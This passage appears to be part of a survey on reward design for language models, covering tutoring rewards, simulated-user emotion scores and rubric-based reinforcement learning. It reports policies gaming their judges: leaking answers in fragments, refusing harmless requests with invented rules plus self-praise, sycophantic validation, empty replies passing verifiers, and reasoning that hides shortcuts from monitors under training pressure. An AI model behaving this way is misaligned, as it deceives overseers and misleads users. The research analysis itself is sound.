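A reply's reward is the average of this score over several simulated continuations. In one case, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply that wrote the program straight away, with some unrequested changes to the text. The forward-looking score was higher for a reply that first asked what the user wanted, because the program that followed passed every test.

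Training on such scores can also make a model ask for clarification too often. After training on coding conversations, the model was tested on reading questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. A tutor rewarded for a good later result could similarly learn to ask questions when it should explain.

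Emotional support is a harder case because there is no task to complete. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate users with a persona, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9, with little loss in mathematical ability. The trained model also praised users and expressed deeper empathy more often.

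By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the benchmark, so part of that rise may be skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3. In casual conversation, which the training hadn't covered, the trained model scored 62.1 and GPT-4o scored 80.9. Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding and reserved user. Training with it produced worse models, even when they were tested with that user (44.7, against 59.6 for training with the default user). They suggest that a user who is rarely satisfied gives the model too little to learn from. This is consistent with the trouble GRPO has when every attempt in a group fails, although these runs used a different algorithm, PPO.

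Wang and colleagues call RLVER's emotion scores verifiable because each one follows from explicit reasoning about the character, but no fixed check confirms them. The reward is a language model's estimate of how a user would feel, which is closer to an approval rating than to a test result. In TutorRL, a program compares the student's answer with a known number, regardless of what the student thinks of the tutor.

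In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from 0% to 50% and retrained the model each time. They then tested each version on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the people voted at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure did not change when the training set had no validation-seeking users, and it rose by 3 to 4 points for each 10 percentage points of them added.

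The model could tell the two groups of posters apart as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both. It hardly helped people to ask explicitly to be told if they were wrong. Wrongful endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 for those who made no request. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policy had no information about which users wanted validation, so it learned one standard for everyone. When they gave it each user's goal, it endorsed the validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the rest.

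Testing what the student can do avoids this particular problem. The algebra student may want to hear that 3x + 4 = 21 is correct, but agreeing with her won't help her find x = 3. Rewarding a later outcome improves on rewarding approval only if that outcome is something other than approval.

### The answer stays in view

In TutorRL's test, the student retakes the same problem with the tutor's words still in view. If the tutor wrote "x is 3", the student can pass by copying it, without having learned to solve the problem.

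The solve rate therefore rewards the tutor for telling the student the solution, and the penalty has to counteract this. Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, object that the reward and the penalty conflict, so the quality of the teaching depends on how well they are balanced. The method gives no rule for choosing λ. The right value presumably changes with the student and the difficulty of the problem, yet each run uses the same value for all students and problems. Macina and colleagues instead reward their own tutor, EDUARDO, according to how the student does on a different problem, with the tutor's words hidden from the student.

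The penalty also works only when a judge notices the leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes broke the answer into fragments, asking questions as trivial as "2+3=?". The student technically produces the answer, and the solve rate goes up. In the calculator dialogue, the tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, gave away the key step by telling the student that the original number must be 9², which left only the multiplication.

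When Macina and colleagues retested a TutorRL model in their own environment, it handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the untrained Qwen model. The original paper reported 29.3% for the same untrained model, so the two measurements are not equivalent. The newer one used a much stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted the solution as handed over if the tutor left only trivial work. TutorRL scored somewhat better than its starting model on an independent measure of pedagogy, 6.78 against 5.75. But the ten-point drop in handing over solutions is far smaller than the original results would suggest, and it is what one would expect if the tutor had mostly learned to avoid giving away answers in ways its own judges could recognize.

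## Does a stronger judge make the reward trustworthy?

Macina and colleagues retested a TutorRL tutor with a stronger judge and found that the tutor handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues. Using the stronger judge during training should fix this if the tutor leaked answers because its original judge was weak. Sceptics think the fault lies with optimization itself. They argue that a better judge makes fewer mistakes, but training will eventually exploit the ones that remain, so a better judge only delays the problem.

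*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies the sceptics' argument to AI agents that break safety rules. The agent receives a reward for completing its mission and loses some of it when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Breaking a rule therefore raises the agent's expected reward whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty.

The same calculation applies to a tutor. In the earlier TutorRL example, telling the algebra student that x is 3 gave a solve rate of 1.0, and asking her to try x = 1 gave 0.5. With a penalty of 1.5 and a judge that catches a leak with probability p, telling earns 1 − 1.5p on average, which is more than 0.5 if p is below one third. If the judge catches 90% of plain leaks, they earn −0.35 on average, which is worse than asking. But if it catches only 20% of leaks that the tutor has broken up into tiny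 questions, those earn 0.7 on average, so training favours them.

A better judge raises p. Baum grants that this helps, but he argues that training can also lower p by making the model better at evading the monitor, so that more training makes the model less safe. His argument is about incentives, so it can't establish whether a real model will find a way to evade the monitor, or how soon.

### A policy that fooled the better judge

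*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers treated a large model's scores as the truth. Their "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before answering. It rated replies to ordinary chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 scored examples.

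Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Then they practised, with a reward for getting close to the gold score:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² ÷ 81

Missing by 3 points lowers the reward by 0.11, and missing by 9 reduces it to zero. The practice mostly fixed formatting. Malformed outputs, such as ones that never stopped, fell from 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs to less than 1%.

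The team trained three chat models against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the models' responses to 1,000 new requests. For every policy trained against a judge without reasoning, the training judge's score climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell steeply. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

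The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the gold score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. The policy built from Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added a favourable review of its own reply. The team found this pattern throughout the more than 100 replies they read. When one user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, and the gold judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. A tutor that had learned to do this would refuse to discuss brackets and persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

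The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards against manipulative replies, because the team had seen such replies in pilot runs. The team tried several more times to warn the judge about this particular trick, but none of the warnings worked.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a fixed competitor. Llama-3.1-8B is a far weaker model than Gemini 2.5 or OpenAI's o3, but the Llama policy won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 won 85.2% and o3 won 92.4%. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two replies instead of scoring one, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 won 86.8%.

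This result shows that a small policy can fool much larger judges, but it won't necessarily do so every time. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two judges may share weaknesses that another company's model lacks. The policies built from the other two chat models also did less well on Arena-Hard.

The reasoning judges closed the gap between the training score and the gold score, as intended. But the gold score had stopped measuring quality, and the only way to find that out was to read the replies.

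### Accurate judges that are easy to fool

A developer choosing a judge would normally test several on replies with known scores and pick the most accurate. Liu and colleagues also ran this test, using 738 examples. They measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
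|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by practice alone | 85.1 | failed to stay high |

A judge's agreement with the gold score did not predict how well training went. Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge collapsed. Policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row got better gold scores than policies from two judges with higher agreement. This is probably because the agreement test uses ordinary replies, and training soon moves a policy away from producing them.

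Written rubrics didn't stop policies from learning to exploit the trained judge. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, which raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 but the trained judge's by only two points. In this experiment, though, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall score instead of marking each criterion separately.

The judges in the last two rows differ by less than a point in agreement, yet only the one that copied the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to that reasoning is essential. Copying the reasoning may have passed on the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, so that a trick that worked on the small judge also worked on the gold judge, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

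Judges that reasoned for longer also worked better. Those trained to reason for about 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those that used about 200, and both did worse than those that used nearly 1,000.

A judge can be accurate and still easy to fool, even when its job is simple. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges that only have to decide whether a maths answer matches a known one. They gave the judges 14 kinds of empty reply, containing only filler or an assurance that the answer is right.

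One of the judges is a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one kind of empty reply on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. In training on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Size didn't guarantee safety either. A judge with 35 billion parameters, released in 2026, accepted one kind of empty reply on 84.7% of problems. The smallest judge, xVerify, has half a billion parameters. It accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in any run. This is the best evidence for the optimists, since a policy can't exploit a judge that reliably rejects the flaws the policy can produce. But xVerify was given the right answer and had to reject only known kinds of empty reply.

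### Which mistakes a policy finds

Every judge makes some mistakes, so a developer needs to know which of them training will turn up. Lyu and colleagues predict this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = replies per step × how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

A flaw's exposure is the number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 replies per step, the policy produced one kind of empty reply 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so the exposure was 3.3. The policy produced a second kind only 0.59% of the time, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first kind from step 60, though a developer who tested only the judge would have worried about the second.

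The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, as predicted. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first flaw in 6 of those runs, and the policy's production rate alone in 2. The time before the policy exploited a flaw was roughly proportional to 1 ÷ exposure, so halving how often a judge accepts a flaw should roughly double that time.

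The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these flaws unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 replies. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on examples before reinforcement learning began. In the main runs, planted replies made up about a quarter of those examples. Because that share is high, the team ran six more experiments with only 3% to 3.8% planted, and exposure again predicted the first flaw in all six. With nothing planted, the policy exploited no flaw within 300 steps.

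All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The GRPO advantage explains why, because a reward that is rare in its group gets a bigger push. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all replies to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of replies to easy ones. An accepted empty reply therefore got about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. (The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the full explanation.)

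The result comes from mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so applying it to teaching is an inference, but it seems a fair one because the multiplication doesn't depend on the subject. Measuring how often a judge wrongly accepts bad teaching is harder, because it requires agreement on what bad teaching is. Developers could do it for clear-cut flaws, such as leaking the answer in fragments. They could write a few hundred replies with that flaw, count how many the judge accepts, and check how often the untrained tutor writes such replies. They should probably look first at the problems on which the tutor rarely earns a reward.

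Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get closer to qualitative goals by using open-ended replies, but they have to invent the judge's flaw. Their test environment is called CHERRL. It takes the score from an ordinary rubric judge and adds a bonus for some irrelevant feature:

score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the feature, otherwise 0)

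The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set layout. CHERRL records the clean score and the bonus separately, which shows when a policy starts to exploit the bonus. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. Testing each feature on each kind of task gave eight settings, and the policy hacked the judge in six of them.

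| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature is more common in good replies or in poor ones, using replies from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good replies contain self-praise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32% of poor replies do, the odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47. Dividing 0.25 by 0.47 gives a ratio of 0.53, which is below 1 because self-praise is more common in poor replies. A ratio above 1 would mean that it is more common in good replies.

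On each task, the more a feature tended to accompany good work, the sooner the policy adopted it. Training reinforces whole replies, so anything that tends to appear in good replies becomes more common too. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, such a feature's exposure grows even without the bonus. The evidence comes from only six runs with one small model, but the pattern is clear enough to take seriously.

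A judge's bias is riskier when it favors something good tutors already do. Good tutors encourage their students, so if a judge slightly overrates encouragement, a policy would probably learn to exploit that early in training. A bias toward rudeness would be safer because good tutors are rarely rude.

In the remaining two settings, the policy never learned to use the feature, which was phrases of blessing on the instruction task and a fixed layout on the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's replies for it to find them in the time available.

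The damage varied a lot. On a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7. Clean training raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On the health benchmark, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for particular words still raised it to 44.4, even though the policy learned to pursue the bonus. Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as its judge, did not reveal some of the damage. The policy that had learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for clean training.

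### When the judge reads the model's reasoning

Another way to strengthen a judge is to show it the private reasoning that many models write before they reply. A tutor whose reasoning includes "I'll just give her the answer" is easy to catch, and developers may be tempted to penalize the tutor for writing that.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It analyses an existing small run of this kind, which played no part in any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

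Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

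Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer no longer received the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their reports as a training signal, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This gives up some of what a strong judge could add to the reward so that developers can still trust the monitors' reports. Mowshowitz thinks companies' indirect uses of these reports haven't yet put enough pressure on models to make monitoring much less reliable, though he says monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. For a tutor that reasons privately, the equivalent policy would be to check the reasoning for signs of trouble but leave it out of the score.

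### What a stronger judge buys

A judge doesn't need to be perfect to take away the incentive for a particular flaw. Under GRPO, a flaw gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's replies in general. Lyu and colleagues give the average push as proportional to

(acceptance rate of the flaw − acceptance rate of all replies) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

where q is the acceptance rate of all replies. Take a flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time. On hard problems, where it accepts 20% of replies overall, the result is +0.25 and the flaw spreads. On easy problems, where it accepts 65%, the result is −0.73 and the flaw dies out. This is a partial answer to the sceptics. If a better judge lowers the 30% to 10%, the flaw loses ground on the hard problems as well, and more training will suppress it.

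But each patch fixes only one flaw. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues patched a single flaw with a rule that always rejected it, and the policy exploited a different one in every run. Patching the flaw that the policy had exploited before delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another. Reducing a judge's bias without removing it also seems to delay hacking more than prevent it. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of CHERRL's bonus between 0.3 and 1.0, a larger bonus sped up the hacking, but the policies still found the features in the same order.

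Delaying reward hacking is useful if developers stop training in time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a larger judge without reasoning reached a higher peak, and a developer who stopped there would have a better model. Finding the peak requires some evidence besides the reward. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early replies with late ones and looks for habits that have spread. It never saw the clean score, yet its best version located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases. Each run had only one planted bias, while a real judge has many, so developers would face a harder task.

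A stronger judge cannot prevent every failure. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, trace hacking to flaws in the rubric as well as to mistakes by the judge. If the rubric leaves out something important, a judge that applies it without error can still give a high reward to a response that lacks it.

Strong judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Having the judge compare pairs of replies made training about six times slower.

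Liu and colleagues suggest putting some of that effort into training judges against attacks, revising their prompts and rubrics as training goes on, and combining several judges. Combining judges should help most when they make different mistakes. TutorRL's four verdicts all came from one model, so a leak the model couldn't recognize could pass all four.

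## Do models trained on rubrics improve, or only satisfy the rubric?

Judges built from one model may share blind spots, so a check on rubric training should use judges from several companies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work at Scale AI, and one of them is the first author of *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the criticism comes from people who helped develop the method.

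A rubric score can rise without better answers in two ways. The judge may make a marking error, crediting a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, the model whose scores Liu and colleagues treated as the truth. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects. The reference judges' scores did not affect training.

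### When the judge marks wrongly

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the current model answer 300 test prompts. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited this time but not the time before, and asked how much of that new credit was undeserved:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

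Suppose a tutor's latest reply newly earns 3 points for naming the student's error and 1 point for encouragement. If all three reference judges find that it doesn't name the error, the exploitation rate is 3/4, or 75%. If only two judges find this, the rate is zero, so the measure is cautious.

| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
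| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same climb of about 25 points.

The high starting levels are partly a product of the measure, which counts only criteria whose verdict has just changed. Borderline cases probably change most often. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, far below the 39% on this measure. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer while undeserved credit is given as often as before. The contrast between the two judges is therefore better evidence than either judge's figures alone.

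The model trained with the weak judge still improved overall. In medicine, the reference judges' score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. On the HealthBench benchmark, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7%. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its own figures give about a fifth. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose to 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

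Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 undeserved credits and had GPT-5.4 describe what had gone wrong in each. They fall into three types of similar size, shown here with examples from tutoring:

- Accepting part of a compound requirement (36%). The criterion asks the tutor to name the error and explain why it is one, and the judge accepts a reply that only names it.
- Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it (35%). The tutor writes "look at the bracket again", and the judge credits it with explaining that the 3 multiplies the 4.
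- Matching too loosely (29%). The criterion asks for a question about the missing 3 × 4, and the judge accepts any question about brackets.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. The proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses increasingly often without finding new ones.

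*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tests how much a judge's verdict depends on what the answer contains. In its opening example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge still gives it credit.

To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. These judges respond to the content, but much less than a rubric's author would assume. If a tutoring rubric gave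 3 points for asking a question, and its judge behaved like GPT-4o-mini, a reply with the right sort of remarks but no question would still get those points 82% of the time, so asking the question would add only about half a point on average.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

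The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the result of the same comparison on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
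| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in almost every other respect. Their average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Using a stronger judge during training helped but didn't solve the problem. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. In science, even the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

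The team attributes this to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria by type and found that 90.2% of the total weight goes to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% goes to avoiding something or being correct throughout. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer might be padded, misleading or beside the point.

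After training, the model met 42.5% of the more heavily weighted inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while its success on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

### How much weight the reversal can bear

HealthBench scores kept rising under the strong judge until step 350 and then held, but this does not rule out that the answers got worse. HealthBench is an outside benchmark, but it also marks answers against rubrics, and 76% of its weight rewards answers for what they include. In the repeated comparison, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while the rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

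Still, the trained model did much better in the HealthBench comparison, where judges without a rubric preferred the original model on only 57% of prompts, excluding ties. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoidance (22.5%), which fits the team's explanation. But HealthBench also uses different prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

The instructions for judging without a rubric can also affect the scores, because the scale for factual correctness counts mistakes regardless of answer length. An answer with one or two false claims gets 5 out of 7, and an answer with five or more gets 1. If a tenth of a model's claims are wrong, a 20-claim answer contains two errors and gets 5, while a 50-claim answer contains five and gets 1. Judges are also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

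The team's own analysis suggests that something like this happened. Answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.008). The trained model may be about as reliable per claim as before but make many more claims. That would still be worse for patients, because they would read more false statements.

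The reference judges agree with human experts about as well as gpt-oss-120b does. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria in each subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with those marks, the reference judges scored between 79 and 81, gpt-oss-120b just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. When the reference judges reject a credit that gpt-oss-120b gave, it therefore isn't clear which is right, and some of the strong judge's exploitation rate may be ordinary disagreement. The expert marks also cover only single criteria. No person compared whole answers from the original and trained models, so the preference for the original rests entirely on language models' judgments.

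The link to the rubrics' structure is also a correlation. Nobody ran the natural test, which would be to retrain the model on rubrics with more weight on avoidance, and each setup had only one training run. The direction of the result still seems sound, because each of the three judges, from three companies, preferred the original model on at least 68% of prompts, and the near-tripling in length doesn't depend on any judge.

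### Remedies for marking errors

The most direct remedy is to give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, where some criteria have exact answers and others don't. For an exact criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value out of the response, and a program compares that value with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't report that value when the response doesn't contain it. It doesn't see the image either, because it might then solve the problem itself.

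The scorer was tested on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, including some with reasoning about the problem but no final answer and others written to deceive.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit when there is no final answer | Wrong credit for deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Correct answers and image visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
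| No program to compare values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three setups perform about equally on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to prefer the full method. Its gains on bad responses are modest, but they matter because training reinforces whatever earns undeserved credit. Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies trained only on whether the final answer was right.

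Their scoring also makes some criteria essential. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no credit for the others, much like PEARL's gate on completeness. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality still limits their method, which can only apply the criteria it receives.

Another approach is to keep an imperfect judge but make its errors harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. A habit that satisfies one vague criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

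GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, was used for checking. The 8-billion-parameter results below use new prompts with different rubrics.

| Training | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric every time | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
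| About half the criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with and without dropout are close, and the gains of 2 and 7 points appear mainly later, after ordinary training has started to decline. Dropout therefore helps a developer who trains for too long much more than one who stops at the right time, but it doesn't stop the decline. In science, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit on about 30% of all criteria where the stronger judge rejected it, down from 37%.

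Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer. Removing near-duplicate criteria as a group worked better than removing each one independently. If two criteria both reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time when removed independently, but half the time when removed as a pair.

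The stronger judge in these experiments also grades with rubrics, so the results don't show whether dropout helps with qualities the rubric leaves out, and there is no obvious reason it should. Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it suits long rubrics such as the medical ones, which averaged about 30. The four-item algebra rubric could lose only one criterion at a time.

Fan and Yoon change how the judge awards credit. For each criterion, their judge separately scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Between training stages, their system also rewrites vague criteria (for example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location") and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails.

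On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, the method beat ordinary GRPO by between 6 and 20.4 points, depending on the model. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, came within 2 points of the method on every model, so a simple change to the training formula may give much of the same improvement. On a hard subset of HealthBench, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, which is a small effect for a single training run.

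A developer can also try to stop training before marking errors do much damage. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training succeeds. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' score peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end. But the signal compares the policy with its own rubric-following answers, so it can't detect problems caused by following the rubric.

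### Remedies for omissions

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that looks for missing rubric criteria during training. For each prompt, it compares eight pairs of answers from the current policy and an earlier version, which yields about eight new criteria. Chen and colleagues cover the method in their survey.

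One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards only the statement that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Some of the new criteria in their experiments, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", were aimed at padding.

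They also prove that the error in the direction of a training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Finding one important missing criterion can therefore help more than finding several trivial ones.

Their results on AlpacaEval, which reports how often a model's answers beat a competitor's, also provide separate evidence that omissions matter:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
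|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus general requirements for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Rubrics revised during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Revising the rubrics improved both the raw and length-adjusted win rates, though it raised the adjusted rate no more than attaching the general requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues use. On Arena-Hard, the revised rubrics scored higher, 56.5% against 53.8%.

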